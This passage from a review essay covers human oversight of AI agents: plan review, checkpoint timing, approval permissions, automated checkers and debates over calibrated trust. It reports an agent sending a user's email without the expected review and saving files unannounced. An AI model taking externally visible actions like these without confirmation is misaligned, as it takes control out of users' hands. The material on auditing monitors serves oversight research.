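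| Reviewing the finished work | Judging the result as a whole | Comes after any harm or wasted work |

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effects of involving users in an agent's planning and execution. The study had 248 participants and used an agent based on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action. Three of the six original plans were flawed. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

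| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed some of the currency exchanges, where the plan had combined two transactions in one step and the agent carried out only one. But editing made all three good plans worse on average, and more people ended up with the wrong alarms. Taking part in execution helped significantly only with the trip, where people could reject an itinerary that didn't match the request. Being involved also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

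People edited good plans as well as bad ones because they couldn't tell them apart. They usually said yes when He and colleagues asked whether a plan would lead to the right outcome. They were right 75% to 97% of the time on tasks that began with a good plan, but only 3% to 27% on tasks that began with a flawed one. Being able to edit the plan did not improve these judgements. The flaw in the currency plan also broke a formatting rule specific to this agent, so people might be better at spotting a plan that misunderstands what they want.

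Even a perfect review of the plan would have left many errors, because the result was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan (33%). Current agents execute plans far better, but a person who approves a plan for a day's work still knows little about how the agent will carry it out.

Checks at milestones can catch some of those errors early. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use commercial agents. The participants commonly looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimize the total time this process takes.

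A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each step fails with a small probability f, a check takes c minutes, and inspecting or redoing one step takes t minutes. With a check every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. An error makes the user inspect the steps before it and the agent redo the steps after it, which together come to about k steps, so errors cost about ftk per step. The total is lowest when

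k = √(c/(ft))

If a check takes 4 minutes, a step takes 1 minute and 1% of steps fail, the best gap between checks is 20 steps. If the failure rate falls to 0.25%, the best gap only doubles, to 40 steps. The frequency of checks should therefore fall more slowly than the failure rate.

Zhou and colleagues had 48 people try both their schedule of intermediate checks and a single check at the end, in a simulation of online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Their model assumes that people notice every error at a checkpoint, but the eight people in the earlier study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Missing an error at a checkpoint can do extra harm because the user then treats all the earlier work as correct and later looks for the problem in the wrong place.

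Auditing a random sample suits frequent, low-stakes tasks. Suppose the clerk checks one domestic invoice in ten, and a new model version raises the error rate from 1% to 20%. The clerk will find the first error after about 50 invoices on average, and about ten of those will be wrong. That may be acceptable for invoices that someone can correct at the end of the quarter, but not for payments.

How well reviewers catch errors in finished work depends heavily on what they see. In an exploratory study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so part of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. The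 list also took the longest to use.

Listing assumptions is still sensible, because people can't specify everything in advance. When the researchers asked the agent to compare aquarium tickets, it assumed the family did not live in the state, where residents pay a different price. A person reviewing the plan might never have thought about residency. Some participants also changed what they wanted after seeing partial results, so even a good plan can become outdated before the task ends.

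### Which actions people want to approve

A policy based on costs may not match what people are comfortable with. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
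| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said it was a problem that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop for a final review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret: people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked permission before acting. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

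The researchers suggest that people react more to actions that are irreversible and visible to others than to high stakes. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the student still decided what to submit. The comparison is confounded because the email also had the lowest success rating, which could explain some of the lost trust, and because every student did the tasks in the same order. Another agent might have shown a preview.

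Pochampally and colleagues propose a management layer between the user and the agent, with four parts:

- The agent shows a preview and asks for confirmation before an irreversible or externally visible action.
- Users set permissions for each kind of action, such as always asking before sending email but never before searching files.
- A running log shows which files the agent has read, created or changed.
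- The screen clearly separates advice from actions.

The researchers have outlined this layer but not tested it. They warn that people given too many settings may choose ones that are far too permissive or too strict. The permissions also depend on the kind of action, not on how reliably the agent has performed it. A user might require approval for every email long after the agent had become reliable at routine ones, or let it edit files freely because edits seem harmless. Showing the agent's recent error rate beside each permission could help people adjust their settings.

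### Short waits and divided attention

A policy also has to fit the way people work while an agent is busy. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits of up to a few minutes. They found that watching the agent felt like wasted time, while switching to something else broke users' concentration. They then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one that lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified and suggests ideas to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can think aloud without triggering an unwanted action.

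Sixteen people made short videos or web applications with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, the share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs fell from 35% to 13%, and six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a 7-point scale, partly because suggestions about later steps gave people too much to consider at once. Pu and colleagues did not report whether the finished videos and applications were better. Spending less time on other tabs may not help someone who has other work to do.

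Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, take the opposite approach and try to make it easy for users to leave. They propose that a task should continue in the background while a small display shows its current state, so that users can return briefly to change the goal, adjust a setting or check progress without rereading a conversation. They built a desktop prototype, Orvlet, and demonstrated it with simple tasks such as playing music and running a timer, but they present no user study. They also leave open how to combine requests from several agents, since grouping them reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent request.

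Sidecar better suits creative work in which the user's wishes are still changing and an early correction saves a lot of rework. A quiet background display fits tasks that the agent may do without asking, whether or not it must report them afterwards. For tasks where the agent must ask first, the display needs a signal that people will notice.

### Letting software approve routine actions

Even a good policy can produce more review requests than a person can read. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a mix of fixed and flexible checkpoints. Some actions always require human review, and the software that coordinates the agents can request additional reviews if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

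Software can also take over routine approvals. Suppose a person now spends five seconds on each of 1,000 prompts. If an automated check handled 980 of them, the person could spend about four minutes on each of the other 20 without taking more time overall. The case for automating routine approvals is strong, since Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

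The user then has to know where the checker is reliable. Suppose it stops 99% of dangerous deletions but only 60% of messages that would reveal private information. The user should let it handle deletions but keep reviewing messages personally. An average of about 80% would hide this difference. People also never see the actions that the checker wrongly allows unless someone audits them.

The checker therefore needs its own track record for each kind of action. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, and count how many the checker misses. If the checker stopped all 60 of 60 planted messages, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for such messages below about 5%. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of danger someone had thought to plant. For actions that could do irreparable harm, a fixed limit is safer than another model's judgement.

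Some systems have the agent review its own work. In the workflow described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent looks for ambiguities before carrying out a plan, and asks the user about any unresolved choice that matters before starting the work that depends on it. It reviews its results after running a plan, or after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and can then correct the work, ask a question or report a qualified conclusion. This can spare the user minor questions, but an agent that has misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding in its review.

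### Measuring whether people adjust

People must revise a delegation policy to keep it matched to reliability, so they need a record of how they actually delegate. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) shows why asking about trust isn't enough. Its 56 participants, nearly all engineering students, each judged an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

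People chose verification in 59% of cases, rejection in 29% and full delegation in 12%. Even when they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they chose to verify or reject 79% of the time. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each additional video, although trust showed no similar trend. People may have grown comfortable with the AI or become tired. Their choices had no consequences, so the study measured their intentions rather than their actual behavior.

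Chiatti and colleagues propose recording behaviour instead, in what they call enacted delegation traces. For each task, a trace covers three things:

- Scope is how much of the work the person hands over, and how central that part is to the result.
- Oversight is what the person does to inspect, verify or revise the AI's work.
- Recovery is whether the person notices a problem and takes back control.

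Software could collect these from ordinary actions, such as assigning a section, opening a source or undoing an edit. The researchers also want to record time pressure, the stakes and how competent the AI seems to the user, since the same behaviour can have different causes. They have not yet built or validated the method.

Traces could reveal changes that people don't notice in themselves, but reviewers need to compare them with the agent's error rate. Suppose a trace shows that the clerk checked 80% of foreign invoices in March and 20% in June. If the assistant's error rate on them fell from 20% to 3%, the clerk was right to check less, because a five-minute check isn't worth the time when the error rate is below 5%. If the error rate stayed at 20%, the clerk is now relying on the assistant too much. The trace would look the same in both cases, so someone still has to check a random sample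 of the invoices the clerk accepted.

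## Is the right level of trust the right goal?

Calibrated reliance assumes that a system's reliability on a task determines how much people should rely on it. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, disputes this. He argues that people trust and mistrust the same system in several ways at once, for particular tasks and conditions, rather than holding one attitude with a correct value. In his view, they also have to keep exploring what the system can do.

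### Several kinds of trust at once

When researchers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology, many immediately answered "Never!", even though they can't work without radar and computers. Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, call this attitude antitrust, the certainty that a technology will fail at some point and need a workaround. It is one of the seven kinds of trust they list, which are shown here with examples from the accounts clerk's work.

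| Kind of trust | Belief about the system | What the clerk might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Its output is right | Accept every figure |
| Skeptical | Some of its output may be right | Treat each figure as a suggestion |
| Circumscribed | It is right for now, or for one kind of task | Accept domestic invoices only |
| Contingent | It is right in some circumstances | Accept foreign invoices that include no discount |
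| Swift | There is no time to doubt it | Accept everything an hour before a deadline |
| Antitrust | It is certain to cause trouble | Keep the tax tables open beside it |
| Swift antitrust | Something has happened, and any output may now be wrong | Stop using it after hearing of a faulty update |

The clerk could hold several of these attitudes on the same afternoon, and a single trust rating would blur them together.

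Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish justified from unjustified trust and distrust. Novices who think computers are infallible need help moving towards justified distrust, while experienced people who have become jaded need help moving the other way. The essay describes calibration as making such shifts within a "constantly morphing space", so it revises the idea of calibration without rejecting it. John D. Lee, of Lee and See, co-wrote the essay.

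The essay's categories are not clear-cut. Elsewhere it equates antitrust with unjustified mistrust, although forecasters who expect their equipment to fail may be right. Judging whether trust is justified also requires comparing it with the system's actual reliability, as calibration does.

### Making sense of the work and the tool

Four years later, in *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation*, Hoffman objected that most models treat trust as a state whose level can be estimated. Building on two existing models, he described trusting as something that emerges from several mental processes running in parallel. (Macrocognition means thinking in complex work, as opposed to split-second laboratory tasks.)

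The Data/Frame model describes how people make sense of a situation. A frame is a working explanation, and new data can lead a person to keep it or question it. Surprise often starts the process, but people can be surprised only if a frame already led them to expect something else. The Flexecution (flexible execution) model describes how people revise their plans and clarify and change their goals as they act.

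Hoffman applies both models twice, once to the work and once to the technology people use to do it. Suppose the clerk sees a tax total that looks too low. The supplier may have made a mistake, or the assistant may have misread the invoice. The clerk can phone the supplier or reword the request to the assistant. Hoffman places trust in the interaction between making sense of the invoice and making sense of the assistant, and reliance in the interaction between acting on the invoice and operating the assistant.

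A graph of trust against capability leaves out the clerk's decision about whether an odd invoice total is the assistant's mistake or the supplier's. But error rates help with that decision too. If the assistant misreads 10% of invoices of a certain type and suppliers get 1% wrong, an odd total is roughly ten times as likely to be the assistant's mistake, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally likely to produce an odd total.

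Hoffman tested the model by reanalysing records of how expert forecasters reasoned. The forecasters tended to question a frame before keeping it, as the model predicts, and justified mistrust of the technology sometimes led to major changes of plan. Thinking about the technology did not seem to disrupt the forecasting, though Hoffman treats that as a hypothesis to be studied further. He does not report counts for any of these patterns. A model made of closed loops, with no fixed beginning or end, could also fit many different sequences of thought, so the reanalysis is a weak test of the model, although it shows that the model can describe expert work.

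*Trusting as an Emergent* (2024), a later paper by Hoffman, applies the argument to AI. It criticizes lists of factors that influence trust and proposals for how trust can be "designed-in". According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Hoffman wants researchers to study trusting instead of trust as an attitude, because trusting is so dynamic. On this view, users learn to rely on a system appropriately by meeting hard cases at the edge of its competence and finding out how and why it fails. A developer can't give them the right amount of trust with a well-designed display.

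Much of this description is no longer controversial. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that trust in AI is not one thing and that it varies with the system, the person and the context. The dispute is over what this implies for design and measurement.

### From information to relationships

In 2021, Lee and the human-factors researcher Erin Chiou proposed that designers should support the process of trusting by making automation responsive, rather than aim to maximize or calibrate trust. Chiou has since developed the idea with Jessica R. Lee. Their *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* contrasts this relational view with an informational one, in which a person supervises a machine and performs well if the right information arrives at the right time.

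Chiou and Lee accept that people need information but doubt that it is enough. In complex work, either the person or the machine always has information the other lacks, and people sometimes have to make difficult decisions whatever the display shows. Too much information can also tire people until they hand both the work and the feeling of responsibility to the machine. Chiou and Lee therefore study how well the person and the machine adapt and cooperate as a pair.

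The clerk's trust in the assistant can be perfectly calibrated while the firm loses time. The clerk rightly believes that the assistant gets 99% of domestic invoices right. The clerk loses 100 minutes to each uncaught error, so a five-minute check isn't worth the clerk's time. But if the firm's auditor also loses 900 minutes to each error, a check saves the firm an average of 10 minutes. The checking rule can account for this if someone includes the firm's loss, but examining the clerk's trust wouldn't reveal the problem.

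Interdependence matters for the same reason. Hoffman and colleagues say joint work rests on a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to coordinate and pursue shared goals. People must be able to direct their partner, and each side must respond when the other's situation changes. People who expect little in return for depending on others work cautiously and independently instead. Low trust between parts of an organization can be a useful sign that the organization needs more resources or a different arrangement.

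Responsivity, Chiou and Lee's term for a system's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations, can matter more than accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of foreign invoices right and never asks for help. The clerk's best policy is to check every invoice, which takes 5 minutes each. A second assistant would get only 80% right by itself, but it asks for help with nine tenths of the invoices it would get wrong, and with no others. If the clerk spends 5 minutes on each request and accepts everything else, losing 100 minutes to each accepted error, the average time is 0.18 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 minutes an invoice.

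Asking for help at the right moments is discrimination under another name, however, and a researcher would measure it in the same way.

Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that a relational view must be testable and falsifiable, and that no instrument yet exists for measuring responsivity in human-machine systems. Their team is building one. It listed 15 issues that can affect trust in a machine and grouped them under five criteria:

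- Ability means having the resources for the task, and giving timely notice when they are missing.
- Human-centredness means anticipating the person's needs and noticing when they have missed a signal.
- Collaboration means making clear who does what, and taking the initiative when appropriate.
- Contextualization means monitoring the surroundings, including changes in the machine's own capabilities.
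- Prioritization means putting shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of the person using the machine.

Chiou and Lee then searched the literature, found 2,981 titles and prioritized 315 for full review. They report substantial support for every criterion and no literature that identified gaps. This is a weak test, because a search for studies of adaptability and trust will tend to find work by researchers who think adaptability matters. The criteria can also conflict. An assistant that requires a slow check because the firm wants accurate tax returns does well on prioritization, but may annoy a clerk who wants to go home.

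### The defence of calibration

Defenders of calibration can reply that it never required trust to be fixed or uniform. Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity already allow trust to differ between tasks and change over time. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) describes trust as developing through a dynamic interaction of user, system and situation, with calibrated trust as the best outcome. Researchers outside the relational camp also study this process. *Explicating the trust process* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) explains it with information-processing theory, the approach that Chiou and Lee find too narrow.

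Calibration also gives researchers something to measure. They can compare stated probabilities with success rates, or count how often people accept right and wrong answers. Without a standard of success, they can't test whether a process of trusting is going well. Imagine a clerk who experiments with the assistant every day, questions how each problem is framed and invents workarounds, but still accepts most of its wrong answers. The clerk is trusting just as Hoffman describes, but doing the job badly. A critic of calibration can explain why only by comparing the answers the clerk accepted with the right ones.

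The defence is weaker on how the target is set, because an assistant's success rate, unlike a thermometer's accuracy, depends partly on what the user asks and how. If the clerk experiments and finds a better way of asking, the success rate that their trust should match will rise. A clerk who never experiments can trust the assistant exactly as much as its success rate warrants and still be left with a mediocre rate that they could have improved.

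### What a trust score captures

Whether calibration can be measured also depends on what researchers measure, and many still use questionnaires. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed the most cited and best validated questionnaires and found that asking a single question about trust is still common. Some researchers ask two, either to compare trust in the machine with confidence in oneself or to measure trust and distrust separately. Longer questionnaires cover several factors, such as how well the system performs, how the person relates to it and how trusting the person is in general.

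A single trust score can show whether one group feels more positive about a system than another group does, but not whether that feeling is deserved, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular success rate. The score also hides any differences in trust between tasks.

Even a long questionnaire with good statistics doesn't show that trust is a single thing. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to different questions agree. For k questions with an average correlation of r, its standardized form is

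α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between questions is 0.3, alpha is 0.63 for four questions, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. Razin and Feigh give 0.8 as the minimum for an established scale, so a questionnaire can pass if it includes enough questions, even if they are only loosely related. Alpha also assumes that all the questions measure one factor, an assumption Hoffman rejects.

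Razin and Feigh's findings only partly support Hoffman, though. Despite patchy validation and inconsistent terms, they found that the factors in the better questionnaires converge on a common structure, which suggests that trust has several parts but is orderly enough to model. They studied only what people consciously think and can report, and they left open how those beliefs turn into a decision to rely on something. This gap between reported trust and reliance matters because Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions made people accept more faulty recommendations without significantly changing their trust ratings.

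Scharowski, whose dissertation includes a validation study of trust questionnaires for AI, recommends measuring distrust as well as trust. Browne, in *Trust in Clinical AI*, cites a broader complaint that surveys and experiments are poor at showing how trust changes. That is true of a single questionnaire given at the end of an hour, but researchers could question the same people every week or record what they check. The complaint therefore applies to researchers' usual methods and doesn't show that measurement is impossible.

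### One clerk, two kinds of advice

Neither side has written detailed advice for people who use language-model assistants, but each view implies some. Suppose the clerk starts using a new assistant for foreign invoices. The costs are the same as before, so checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5%.

In the first week, the clerk checks 40 ordinary invoices and finds four errors. For calibration, this is a good start, since the sample is representative and the 10% error rate means the clerk should keep checking. Hoffman's approach would have the clerk also test difficult cases, such as credit notes, faded scans and invoices in two currencies. Choosing difficult invoices would give a misleading error rate, but a random sample can miss rare kinds. A kind that makes up 2% of all invoices has a 45% chance of not appearing among 40 ordinary ones.

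Then the assistant reads "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter instead of one thousand two hundred and fifty. The error rate rises from 10% (4 in 40) to about 12% (5 in 41), so someone who tracks only the average has little reason to change anything. Calibration with high resolution would lower trust only in German invoices, or perhaps in all invoices that use points to separate thousands, but the clerk doesn't yet know which group is right. Hoffman's model is more helpful here because the surprise reveals a frame the clerk hadn't noticed, the assumption that the assistant reads numbers as an accountant does. The clerk can question that frame by changing the punctuation on a few invoices and seeing which ones the assistant misreads.

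The clerk now adds a line to each request that explains the number format, and the next 20 invoices are all correct. A clerk aiming for calibrated trust would keep checking for now, because 20 correct invoices rule out only error rates above about 14%. If the added line has in fact cut the error rate from 10% to 2%, the clerk can eventually stop checking and lose 2 minutes per invoice instead of 5. Calibration doesn't measure that 3-minute saving, because the clerk's trust could have been well calibrated both before and after the change. Proponents of the relational view would also question why the clerk has to supply the line at all, since a responsive assistant would ask when a number was ambiguous or remember the answer from last time.

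A month later, the developer releases a new model. Under both views, the old record is now weaker evidence and the clerk should start checking again, but the views differ on what to check. If the clerk keeps adding the extra line and finds few errors, reliance on the assistant with the workaround is well matched to its reliability. But the clerk would never learn whether the new model no longer needs the line, or whether the line now makes it less accurate. To find out, the clerk would have to try some invoices without the line, which a person concerned only with calibration has no reason to do.

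The clerk tries 60 invoices without the line and finds no errors, which puts the error rate just under 5% at most. Calibration gives clearer advice here, which is that the clerk can check a random sample instead of every invoice. Hoffman's view has no stopping rule, since exploration never ends, but if the true error rate is 2%, each further check takes 5 minutes and saves only 2 on average. His view does give a reason not to stop checking altogether. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often keep relying on a system to the same degree while their trust changes, and that a system's performance may be visible only while they are using it. A compromise that takes little time would be to keep a file of ten awkward invoices and run them after each update.

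### What would separate the two views

In this example, Hoffman's approach is mostly useful for identifying the kinds of task that the clerk should treat differently, and calibration for checking whether the clerk's trust matches the results on each. Hoffman is right that no single level of trust suits a general-purpose assistant. But for a given kind of task, model version, burden of checking and set of consequences from errors, there is a right answer about whether to check, even if it later changes. Without that standard, a theory of trusting could not support the claim that novices trust computers too much.

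The views conflict more over what developers should build. If the main problem is that people don't know how reliable an answer is, developers should work on better confidence signals. If the main problem is that people can't explore a system or recover from its mistakes, developers should make it easy to rerun a case with one detail changed, undo an action or teach the system a correction.

The evidence so far can't settle this. Most experiments on calibration last about an hour and use fixed advice, so participants can't improve the system's answers or experience an update. The evidence for the process view comes largely from observing people at work. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for more of this naturalistic research, and its case study of submariners suggests that trust depends on colleagues and working practices as well as on the technology. Such studies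 can reveal influences that laboratory experiments leave out, but they don't compare one design with another. Chiou and Lee plan to test their rubric on human participants, which may show that it measures responsivity but not that responsive tools work better than tools with good confidence signals.

A more decisive study would follow people in real jobs for about six months, using four versions of an assistant built on the same model. One version would show a confidence figure already proven to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, one would support probing and recovery, one would do both, and one would do neither. Halfway through, the researchers would switch all four versions to a newer model and plant a harmless failure of a kind nobody had seen. If each person met one such failure, telling a 40% detection rate from a 60% one would take about 100 people per group. It would take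 more if the researchers assigned whole offices to one version, which they probably should, because colleagues share workarounds.

The researchers would measure the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as the total time lost to checks, errors and repairs. If the tools for probing saved time only when they widened that gap, calibration would explain their benefit, and Hoffman's account would mainly describe how people become calibrated. If the tools saved time without changing the gap, because people got better answers from the assistant or repaired its mistakes faster, calibrated reliance would be too narrow a goal. The weeks after the update would be the most informative, because a confidence figure tuned to the old model could mislead people while those who had learned to probe were finding out what had changed.
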